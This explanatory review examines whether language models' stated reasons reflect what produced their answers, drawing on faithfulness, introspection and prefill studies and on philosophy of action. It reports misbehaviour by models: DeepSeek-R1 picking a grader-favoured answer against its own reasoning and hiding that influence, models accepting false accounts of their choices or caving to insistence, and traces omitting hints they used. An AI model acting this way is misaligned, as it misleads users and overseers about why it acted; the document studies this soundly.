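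The test was whether deleting the named word changed the model's answer. When the models classified short messages as positive or negative, the answer changed for 12.0% of explanations by the smaller of two models before training and 30.0% after. Training on the correct answers alone gave 12.6%. Models trained to name words also got better at rewriting a sentence to reverse their own answer, although they had not practised that form of explanation. But a word like "hate" would affect almost any model's answer, so some of the improvement may come from general knowledge about which words express feeling.

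Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to mention an influence when it matters and leave it out when it doesn't. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then change the text to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit, the added word influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

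They scored the explanations with a measure called Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset. With two yes-or-no variables, the formula is:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of influential words that the explanation mentions, b the number of influential words it omits, c the number of non-influential words it mentions, and d the number of non-influential words it omits. If 50 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the rest, φ is 0.6. A model that mentions every word, or none, scores zero.

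Cheah and colleagues compared two kinds of training on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They first used labelled examples to train the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose from close to zero to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. However, the models often failed to mention the words when asked to explain their answers, which suggests that a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. The second kind of training, reinforcement learning, rewarded the models when the influences mentioned in their explanations matched those that had affected their answers. For inserted words, this raised Phi-CCT, the correlation between mention and influence, from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen.

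Cheah and colleagues determined which words were influential before training began. As training changed the models, their answers may have drifted towards the old labels, which would raise the score without better disclosure. The paper also reports the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training when the inserted text was a hint about someone's opinion, which looks like a copying error.

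### Access or facts about itself

Training could make explanations more accurate by giving a model access to its own processes or by teaching it facts about itself. A person who learns that they usually agree with their boss can say so correctly without noticing it in any particular meeting. Similarly, a model might learn that it tends to defer to a teacher's opinion on hard questions. Another model trained on the same records could learn this too, so comparing the accuracy of their explanations would show how much of the improvement depends on the first model's access to its own processes.

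Plunkett and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this explanation. They trained their models to state the weights of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50. The correlation rose from about 0.5 to about 0.75. Since the training contained none of the tested weights, it can't have taught them and must have helped the models express information they already had. The improvement also extended to preferences the researchers had not trained into the models.

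*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that injected a "pain state" into a model and changed its behaviour. When asked about its state in many different ways, the model reported the pain state hardly more often than in comparison trials. After training, it could name the state without error. A model's failure to report an influence is therefore poor evidence that it lacks information about that influence.

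In other cases, training seems to give a model access it lacked before. Atkinson and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B described its choices poorly after training on the hidden weights. It did markedly better when they allowed training to change only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. They think the model can put a preference into words only if the preference is stored early enough for later layers to use. Tang and colleagues also found that their models could not follow overwritten values if training did not change how they processed the original text. The same model may therefore have ready access to one influence, gain access to another only after training, and have only general knowledge about a third.

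### Reports that depend on the wording of the question

An explanation that depends on the computation may also depend on the conversation. In *Latent Introspection*, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection when the researchers only asked whether one had taken place. When they first showed it a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability after the same injection rose to 39.9%, while the probability of a false "yes" reached only 0.8%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

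For Claude too, the wording of the question affected what it could report. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised one.

The measures in this section don't detect such effects. NSG measures whether an explanation helps predict a model's behaviour, and Phi-CCT measures whether the explanation mentions what changed an answer. Neither compares what the model tells different people. Suppose both Tim's experience and the order of the CVs affected the chatbot's choice. It might mention the order to a manager who suspects it of bias, and the experience to Tim, who wants to know what counted in his favour. Both explanations could depend on the computation and score well, but each would still be an account fitted to the person who asked.

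## The view that giving a reason is taking on a commitment

On the fourth view, giving a reason commits the speaker to treating certain things as counting for or against a choice. When the chatbot tells the manager that it picked Tim for his experience, she can hold it to that later. If it then passes over a more experienced candidate, she can object that the new choice doesn't fit the reason it gave. On this view, a reason is not a description of a mechanism, and it does more than keep a conversation going smoothly.

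### Anscombe's question

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it. As Keshav Singh explains in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, someone who asks this question wants to know what made sense of the action from the agent's point of view. Singh imagines a person spraying a lawn with grass killer in the belief that it is weed killer. If asked "Why are you spraying your lawn?", the person can answer, "To kill these weeds." But if asked "Why are you spraying grass killer?", the person can only reply in surprise, "This is grass killer?", because they were not doing that intentionally. The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk of the body as someone falls asleep, or to cases where the answer merely states a cause.

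By this standard, "because his CV came second" does not answer the manager's question about Tim even if it is true, since nobody thinks coming second counts in a candidate's favour. "Because he has more experience" is the right kind of answer, whether or not experience affected the computation.

### Davidson's challenge

Donald Davidson agreed that a reason shows what the agent saw in an action, but thought this was incomplete. In a 1963 paper included in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* gives the example of Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. Either reason would justify the trip, but on Davidson's account only her reason to meet Carol caused her to go.

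Other philosophers had suggested that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. For example, we understand why a driver raises an arm when we learn that it is a signal. Davidson replied that a driver approaching a turn has a reason to signal, but may have raised the arm for some other reason. Calling the movement a signal explains it only if we already assume that the driver raised the arm to signal.

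The main reply to Davidson is that causation is not enough either. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought of letting go so unnerves the climber that he loosens his grip by accident. His desire caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason. Anscombe argued that finding any causal link would still leave open whether the person had acted for the sake of the end. In her view, an agent's reason depends on how the agent understands the action while doing it. Someone who waves to get your attention understands the waving as a way to get it. Carl Ginet similarly holds that Amelie travels in order to meet Carol if she intends to meet Carol by travelling, whether or not the intention causes the trip.

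Capraru accepts that Ginet's reply meets Davidson's challenge but objects that, if reasons do not cause actions, it is a remarkable coincidence that people so often do what they have reason to do.

Neither side gives much support for taking a chatbot's word for why it picked Tim. Anscombe and Ginet both base an agent's reason on what the agent understood or intended during the action, and the chatbot produced its reason afterwards. If nothing in the chatbot amounted to such an intention when it chose, then Tim's experience was not its reason on their theories any more than on Davidson's.

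### Brandom's scorekeeping

As Muhammad (2026) explains in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, the American philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that anyone who gives a reason, or asserts anything else, takes on a commitment. Other people can then keep score by tracking what the speaker is committed to and whether the speaker is entitled to it. Someone who says that a berry is ripe because it is red may be entitled to this if the berry is a raspberry, but loses that entitlement if it turns out to be a blackberry, because red blackberries are unripe. Speakers are also committed to what follows from their words, whether or not they notice it.

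If the chatbot can commit itself to anything, its reason for picking Tim commits it to the claims that he has more experience than Arya and that experience matters for the job. If the manager points out that Tim and Arya have equal experience, the chatbot should withdraw the reason or find a better one. She can hold it to this without knowing anything about its computation. Unlike an ethnomethodologist, she also has to care whether the reason is correct, because keeping score means judging whether the speaker is entitled to it.

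Muhammad tried this on Claude Sonnet in November 2025, asking whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude recommended regulation instead of a ban, arguing that adults should be free to choose and that AI companions give some isolated people "genuine comfort" despite risks such as dependency. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider, using stronger language that included "manipulative targeting". Claude called these concerns serious but kept its conclusion. It did not explain how freely users can choose if companies are manipulating them.

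Finally, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude acknowledged that this conflicted with what it had said about comfort, and said a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude was better at describing how a rational speaker would revise a view than at revising its own.

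This verdict rests on one conversation and seems harsh. The studies existed only in the prompt, so a conditional answer was reasonable. Claude was also defending a policy rather than explaining a choice it had made. Muhammad admits that many people would hedge in the same way, but replies that others can hold a person to what they said, or to a revision once they make one, while nothing comparable binds Claude.

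Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that undertaking a commitment requires a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction whoever holds it. Chatbots hold no such position, so people keep score on their outputs but the systems undertake no commitments. Fenoglio adds that no evidence about a system's behaviour could show otherwise, but leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

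If Fenoglio is right, some person or company has to take responsibility for the chatbot's reason. The manager can still check whether the chatbot's later choices fit that reason, and a mismatch matters to her no matter who is responsible.

### What would change the decision?

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, show why someone might want such a commitment. They imagine a clinic that uses a simple score to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day:

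score = 1.0 × (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (age over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

Each item in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, and the clinic fast-tracks anyone who scores at least 2. A patient over 65 has an abnormal ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and scores 1.5 while waiting for the result of a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The result comes back elevated, and the score rises to 2.5. A doctor, Dana, asks why the patient is now on the fast track, and the nurse answers, "ECG abnormal plus troponin elevated." Dana can check this by changing the troponin result back to normal, which would take the patient off the fast track. The answer is also a true report, because the clinic used the rule it refers to when making the decision.

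The clinic then adds a chatbot, which also recommends fast-tracking. Dana asks what exactly would change the decision. The chatbot replies that a normal troponin result and a less worrying ECG could. When she asks about changing only the troponin, it says the answer depends on the overall picture, but it would still lean towards fast-tracking. Pafla and colleagues object that the chatbot's reasons sound sensible but don't give staff a small, stable set of factors with known effects.

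They wrote the chatbot's lines, so the scenario illustrates what Dana needs but is not evidence of how chatbots behave. The last reply also makes a more definite claim than they allow, because Dana could test it by entering a normal troponin result and seeing whether the recommendation stays the same. Some models can answer her question quite precisely. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text to change their own answer about it. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

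### Reasons given to a forum

Dana wants a reason she can use, but a regulator or a court may want one it can judge. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment. The paper treats an AI model as a "proxy actor" whose stated reasons a forum can examine, without claiming that the model is morally responsible.

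The researchers worked with three open models of 9 to 12 billion parameters: LLaMA, Qwen and Pixtral. They trained one version of each on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, drawn partly from Reddit, and another on reversed rules written by GPT-5 mini. They then gave the original and retrained models 100 dilemmas. In some, an assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. In others, an administrator finds that favouritism decided an appointment. The model had to conceal or reveal the information, and give a reason. The researchers also varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, so that it encouraged honesty and fairness, encouraged the opposite, or was absent.

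Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had produced them. With no system prompt, 40% of the original LLaMA's reasons were about rules and professional limits, and 40% were about moral principles. After training on the reversed rules, 85% of its reasons were about self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. About 65% of Pixtral's were too, though many of its replies were incoherent, while about 70% of Qwen's reasons were still moral. System prompts had an even stronger effect on LLaMA. With the honesty prompt, every sampled reason from all three versions of LLaMA was about moral principles. With the opposite prompt, 85% of the original model's reasons were self-interested. Each of these LLaMA percentages comes from only about 20 replies.

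Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such reasons may not be faithful, but argue that in an accountability relationship the forum judges the explanation it is given, not internal processes it cannot observe. This is sensible within limits: if a model's stated reason for hiding favouritism is to protect the company's reputation, a forum can reject that justification without looking inside the model.

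But they also want auditors to use the reasons to distinguish actions that look the same but have different motives, which requires the reasons to be accurate reports. A model might conceal information because that option came first, then give a self-interested reason because its training text was full of such reasons. Nguyen and colleagues concede that they cannot cleanly separate the effect of the norms from the effect of the training text's style.

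The difference between what justifies an act and what motivated it also matters when people answer to a human forum, such as a parliament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but some members of the government own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. A parliament that heard only about obesity could judge whether the tax was justified, but not the ministers' motives for introducing it.

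### Testing a commitment

The commitment view suggests a simple test. After a model gives a reason, change the fact it cites and see whether its decision changes. This resembles the tests of simulatability, except that no observer has to predict anything. Rastogi (2026) ran a version of it in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*

The "candidates" were possible answers to factual questions, each with a short profile. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose one film and said it had ruled out another, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to that profile giving a date of death, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length made no difference, and neither sentence had any effect when Rastogi added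 it to the profile of a film the model had not mentioned.

The overall results were less clear. In one part of the largest run, with three models and four options per question, the missing fact led the model to switch to the rejected option in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7. The two sentences had the same result in the other cases, which numbered nearly 350. The difference was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the original three when there were six options. With six options, even the irrelevant sentence led the model to switch more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had rejected than to one it had never mentioned, by 36 cases to 9. Some switches may therefore have little to do with the content of the reason. Others may be proper responses to new evidence, since a date of death can change the right answer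 to a question about who died later.

In about 32% of the specific rejections, before Rastogi changed anything, the model's stated reason was that a profile lacked something it contained. On Brandom's view, the model was never entitled to those reasons.

Rastogi asked each question again in a fresh prompt, so the model could not see the reason it had given. The test therefore measured whether the same fact would affect a new decision, and Rastogi concludes that it is "still unknown" whether the stated reason caused the original one. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) states a similar limit on its own edits, which show that a factor can govern a decision but not how often it does.

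Asking again in the same conversation comes closer to testing a commitment, but it reveals even less about the first decision. Suppose the chatbot picked Tim only because his CV came second, then said it picked him for his experience. The manager adds five years of experience to Arya's CV and asks again, keeping the CVs in the same order. The chatbot can now read its earlier reason in the transcript, and it picks Arya. It has kept its commitment, but the reason influenced only the second choice. *RFEval* (2026), a test of reasoning models, measures whether a model's reasoning and answer are consistent separately from whether the reasoning influenced the answer.

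Failing the test is also ambiguous. If Tim has more experience and is also the only one who speaks Spanish, the chatbot might still pick him after Arya's experience increases. Experience could have contributed to the first choice even though Spanish alone would have been enough.

Developers could also train models to pass. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency, proposes changing the factors a model cited as decisive in its reasoning and training the model so that its new answers fit that reasoning. This might make the model's reasons describe its decisions better, or it might make its later decisions follow whatever reasons it had given. Either result would help the manager predict how the chatbot will sort the next hundred CVs, but only the first would help Arya find out why it rejected her.

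## Whether there was a reason before the question was asked

Arya can learn why the chatbot rejected her only if something led it to reject her before anyone asked. Sarkar thinks chatbots can't report their reasons, and other researchers think they sometimes can, but both sides treat the reason as already there for an explanation to get right or wrong. On the account view, asking the question may create the reason, much as Garfinkel's jurors worked out what had made their verdict correct after they reached it. Whether the reason existed beforehand matters less on the commitment view, because a commitment begins when the speaker makes it.

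For most answers, nobody can check whether a reason existed before the question was asked. Researchers have built artificial cases in which they know what came before the question because they set it up themselves.

### A secret choice that no model had made

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, set up a guessing game for two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options, numbered 0 to 9, each with a two-digit value such as 80 or 47. It told the model to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". Shkolnikov's software wrote "DONE" into the model's turn, later asked which option the model had chosen, and then read off the probability the model gave to each option number.

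After "DONE", the model had no particular choice in mind. Every run of the game had the same text up to that point, and so the same internal states, yet the models' final answers were spread across the ten options. If one run later names 3 and another names 7, the difference can't have existed when the model was supposed to be choosing. It arises when the software picks a token for the final answer.

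Shkolnikov then added a sentence to the system prompt: "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." About 99.9% of the probability now went to 8. When asked for the option's value instead of its number, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. So these models can keep to a secret choice when they have been given one. In another version, the software drew an option at random according to the model's own probabilities and wrote it into the transcript. The model then favoured that option in about 99% of cases.

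The models also had to explain their choice in a sentence beginning "I chose index N because". They defended whichever option the draw had produced. When the system prompt had supplied both the choice and a reason for it, that 8 was an even-numbered option, the models repeated that reason. Shkolnikov's program scored each explanation by the option number in it, so the results are clearer about which choice the models defended than about the reasons they gave.

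Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice, or a later explanation of it, as proof that the choice or reason existed earlier. One study Shkolnikov criticizes is by Luo and colleagues, who interrupted guessing games at several points to ask models for their secret. Because the answers changed during the games, Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' beliefs were drifting. Shkolnikov found similar drift when there was no secret, and almost none when the system prompt contained one.

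An explanation given later is also not evidence that there was no earlier reason. In the guessing game, we can rule out an earlier choice because the runs were identical, not because of anything in the models' later output.

### Where a model could keep a choice

A model that reasons before it replies could make its choice in the reasoning trace, but the choice then survives only if the software keeps the trace. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) studied this using hangman, in which one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters.

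They first proved that a chatbot with only the public conversation to go on can't play properly with every possible word. Let H be the conversation so far, x the next guess and y the reply. The chatbot's replies follow some set of probabilities:

π(y | H, x)

Suppose the board in a game of Hangman reads "_ a _ e" and the next guess is K. The right reply is yes if the secret word is "cake" and no if it is "name". Both words fit everything so far, so the model receives the same text in either case and must assign the same probabilities to its replies. Those probabilities can't guarantee yes for one word and no for the other. The model's internal states are also the same in both cases, because they are computed from that text.

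Baldelli and colleagues then tested four open models over 50 games each. After four turns, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate from a list of five that all fitted the board. A consistent model would say yes only to the word it had revealed. The models did this in 2% to 12% of games when their reasoning was discarded between turns, and in 82% to 98% when they had access to all their earlier reasoning.

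The results were more mixed when the models played patients with a hidden illness, as they might for a medical student practising diagnosis. Keeping the reasoning raised one model's consistency only from 12% to 16%, but another's from 14% to 82%. Without it, some models tended to deny every illness on the list. In Hangman, the larger of two OpenAI models often confirmed several different words, each time as if that had been its word from the start.

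Baldelli and colleagues also documented the Hangman failure in the late-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Newer chatbots that keep their reasoning from turn to turn should do better, provided they write down the secret word in that reasoning.

### People who defend choices they did not make

Psychologists have asked people to explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

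The reasons people gave for swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces they had chosen. Some could only have come from the new face, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman cited the new woman's dark hair. Others could only have come from the original choice, such as a participant saying they had picked a woman for her smile while looking at one who wasn't smiling. So in the same experiment, people made up some reasons on the spot and kept others from when they chose.

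Johansson and colleagues suggest, on what they call a radical reading, that confabulation might be the norm even for real choices. The similarity between the reasons people gave for real choices and the reasons they gave for choices they hadn't made doesn't establish that. A late employee's excuse about her train, for example, would sound the same whether it was true or false.

People can notice a swap without objecting to it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the task with colour photographs, measured participants' pupils and gave them a memory test afterwards. The 41 participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. In the memory test, they identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised. Ten participants never reported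 a swap during the task, and nine of these said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One reacted with "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for having chosen it.

That participant knew the picture was the wrong one and supplied a reason because the situation called for one. The reason was an account in the ethnomethodological sense, and "blindness" or "confabulation" would be the wrong word for it. But participants who let a swap pass may not always have noticed it. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, closer to those in the original study, participants could later pick out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, although their pupils had still widened.

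Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the procedure to the kind of comparison used to train chatbots. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and chose the better one. Four times per person, Wu then showed the rejected reply under a heading that said the participant had chosen it, and asked why. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with the Devil, was then shown a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and praised that reply's "specific and accurate information".

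As in the study of faces, some justifications fitted the original choice better than the swapped one. Some participants who had not objected to any swap described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu points out that such private doubts make no difference to a company collecting the data, because the training program receives the label either way.

### Models told that they had chosen the other reply

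Wu gave a similar task to fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model compared two replies, chose one and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice, for example "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made that reply better. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

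In an early trial, for example, DeepSeek-V3 chose reply B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it accepted this, writing that A "stays focused, clear, and relevant" and finding fault with B. This explanation can't have been a report of what led it to prefer B. ChatGPT similarly explained radish advice it had never given, but in DeepSeek-V3's case the model's actual choice appeared earlier in the conversation.

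In a further test, the models' first message contained only the letter of their chosen reply, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%, although the letter that contradicted it was still in the transcript. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. Six did almost perfectly with or without the reasons, and one did better without them.

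Wu concludes that detection in some models is "shallow text matching" and not self-monitoring. That seems fair for DeepSeek-R1, which could have drawn on its internal states from the moment of choosing but evidently made little use of them. Those states were the same kind whether or not reasons followed. The models that held firm are harder to interpret, because both replies were still in the conversation and a model could have reread them and found that it still preferred B. Checking the transcript is also a good way for a model to find out what it said.

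Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the user correctly named the model's choice but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for two others. Giving in differs from choice blindness, because a model that changes its answer in response to an argument, or to mere insistence, may still be right about what it said before. Nine models could correct a false record of their choice, so most of this compliance can't be a failure to find the original choice.

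A model is also more likely to keep its earlier answer when it can see it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the open model Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and answered again. It changed its mind 13.1% of the time on average when its first answer was visible, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". With the answer visible and no advice, it never changed. The model stood by an answer it could see, as happened with the random draw in Shkolnikov's game.

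### Words that someone else put into the reply

Shkolnikov's "DONE" was a prefill, text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Researchers can use prefills to test whether a model relies on anything besides the transcript to decide what it meant to say, because the transcript presents the inserted words as the model's own.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey filled in Claude's answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether Claude had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Claude typically replied that it was an accident.

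Lindsey then used concept injection to add the pattern for "bread" to Claude's internal states while it was reading the sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude disowned the word less often, and in some replies claimed to have meant it. The text was the same in both versions, so the change must have come from the altered states. Injecting the pattern later, while Claude was reading the question about its intention, had no similar effect. Injecting an unrelated word at the earlier point also worked less well than injecting the matching one. This helps answer Singh and colleagues' objection to Lindsey's other experiment, that a vague sense of something unusual would have been enough to produce the result. It wouldn't be enough here, because an unrelated pattern is unusual too.

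Claude was wrong to say that it had meant "bread", because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the matching state. But its answer did depend on that state, which came before the word. Claude also explained why bread had come to mind, and Lindsey judged these explanations to be confabulated. In one case Claude backed away from its explanation because it was so strange. Claude can therefore draw on an earlier state when it says what it meant, and still make up the reason in the same reply.

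It is unclear what kind of state Claude consulted. It may have been something like a plan to say a particular word, or an impression of the sentence that Claude used to work out afresh what it would have said. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker or absent in other Claude models.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in the open model Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and sometimes prefilled the start of its answer with "Haggis is". The model then had to judge whether the start of its answer had been prefilled. For five such topics, it put the probability of prefilling between 56% and 99%. When the researchers replaced the stored keys and values for the user's question with those from a different question, "Describe haggis", the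 probability fell below 1% for four of the topics and to 16% for the fifth. When the model had answered freely, the same replacement could make it wrongly conclude that the words weren't its own.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model apparently compared the answer with its stored states when the question required it, rather than keeping track of whose words they were as it went along.

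G. and Lindsey describe those states as the model's stored intention. But states computed from "Describe haggis" also encode a request for haggis, so the model may have treated "Haggis is" as the natural way to begin answering that request. On either reading, the verdict depended on earlier internal states as well as on the words in the transcript, but those states may not have amounted to a plan.

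*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that, outside such experiments, some leading models can sometimes tell inserted text (a prefill) from their own, but that success varies a great deal between kinds of conversation. A model might correctly say that the words weren't its own and still go along with them, or return to its usual opinion while accepting the words as its own. Some models were more likely to claim a piece of programming work if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's answer to "did you write this?" is partly about authorship and partly about credit, which is what one would expect of an account made for the conversation.

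### Is a strong tendency already a reason?

Whether a reason existed before the question varied across these experiments. Shkolnikov's models had no earlier choice to report, most of what Wu's models needed was in the transcript, and a few replies about prefills drew on internal states. A critic may accept the last two findings and still reject the one about the secret choice. If a model strongly favours one option before anyone asks, that tendency is why it later names the option. The critic would say that this tendency is a reason, and that Shkolnikov overlooks it because it isn't a decision.

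There is good evidence that such tendencies exist. G. and Lindsey ran the request for a food 50 times, along with seven similar requests for sports, inventions and so on. For every request, the chat model's answers clustered on far fewer topics than the same model's answers before chat training. When a prefill forced the chat model onto another topic, its predictions of the words that followed became less certain. The model seems to have had a tendency toward a particular topic before it produced a word.

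A strong enough tendency can substitute for memory. The proof about Hangman shows that a model without private notes can't keep *every* possible word. But a model that would always think of "cake" in response to a given opening could play faultlessly by arriving at "cake" again on each turn, with no record of having chosen it.

So the objection is right that a model can report a tendency it already has. If a model says that it usually picks haggis when someone asks for a food, this may be true even if there was no moment at which the model decided. Shkolnikov accepts that a model may strongly favour a number when asked for one, and denies only that this is evidence of an earlier hidden commitment.

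However, a tendency doesn't always explain the particular answer. Suppose a model gives Tim a probability of 60% and Arya 40%, and the software draws Arya. Whatever made the model lean towards Tim can't be the reason it picked her. Shkolnikov produced real cases of this by asking the two models yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. Sometimes the model favoured the true answer and the software drew the false one. At the sampling settings used, the false answer could be drawn in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one reply in five was false. If a user asks why the model gave an answer it had ranked second, part of the reason is the random draw. An explanation that lists only points in favour of the answer leaves this out, even if each point did raise the answer's probability.

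Davidson's challenge also applies to settled preferences, because a model can have a tendency before anyone asks about it and still give the wrong reason for it. A model might name 7 in almost every game and explain that 7 is a lucky number. The preference for 7 existed before the question, but the number's reputation for luck may have had nothing to do with it.

The chatbot that picks whichever candidate comes second is very different from the secret-choice game, because its tendency is strong, existed before the manager asked, and decided the outcome. Many everyday questions to chatbots are probably closer to this case than to a silent choice among ten numbers, because the answer has already appeared and some computation made it likely. Claude's addition is an example, because an earlier process existed for Claude to describe.

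## Whether reasoning written before the answer is also an account

A reasoning trace could be an account even though it comes before the answer and may help to produce it. Most accounts follow the conduct they explain, as when Claude explained its addition after giving the answer. But C. Wright Mills noticed that people also prepare explanations for an audience before they act, and that these can help to cause the action.

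DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote something similar when it answered an exam question about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin and understands that she will die without it. The prompt included grading code that accepted only option B, which was to ask a court to appoint a guardian. In its trace, R1 repeatedly concluded that the hospital should respect her refusal, but it kept returning to the code. It considered several reasons for a guardian, including that the hospital might want to avoid liability, which it dismissed as ethically unjustified. The trace ended in favour of respecting her refusal, but R1 answered B. Its reply defended appointing a guardian partly as protection against liability and did not mention the code. The trace therefore contains both evidence of what influenced R1 and an early version of a reason it gave in its reply.

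### How a trace takes part in the computation

Later positions can't draw on the last layer's output directly, but writing a token gets round this, because the software feeds the token back in at the first layer. If each layer counts as one step, a model with L layers can perform at most L steps in sequence before it produces a token. If it first writes n tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain of steps behind the first token of its answer is

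L × (n + 1)

For a model with 60 layers, a trace of 1,000 tokens raises the limit on sequential steps from 60 to about 60,000. A long calculation may therefore need the trace, while a short one may not. The states stored for the trace can also carry information that its words don't express.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the words in a reasoning trace also affect the answer by adding some of their own. They asked three open models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that almost always appeared, such as Albert Einstein. They then began the model's trace with a sentence about avoiding that item, as if the model had written it. For Einstein, one version said that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and another said that he was human and the model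 hated humans. The share of lists containing the expected item fell from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the version.

When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models gave the hatred of humans as the reason in 1% to 18% of replies and the milder reason in 14% to 71%. Otherwise they gave another reason, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. These rates may be a little low, because they include follow-ups to lists that still contained the item. Even so, the models were much more likely to repeat a presentable reason than an ugly one, as one would expect if they were making up accounts for the conversation. However, the inserted sentences were orders, and a model's own reasoning may usually affect its answer less.

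### Planting a hint

To test a trace, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 study, the hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, false metadata containing an answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1. For hints involving unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

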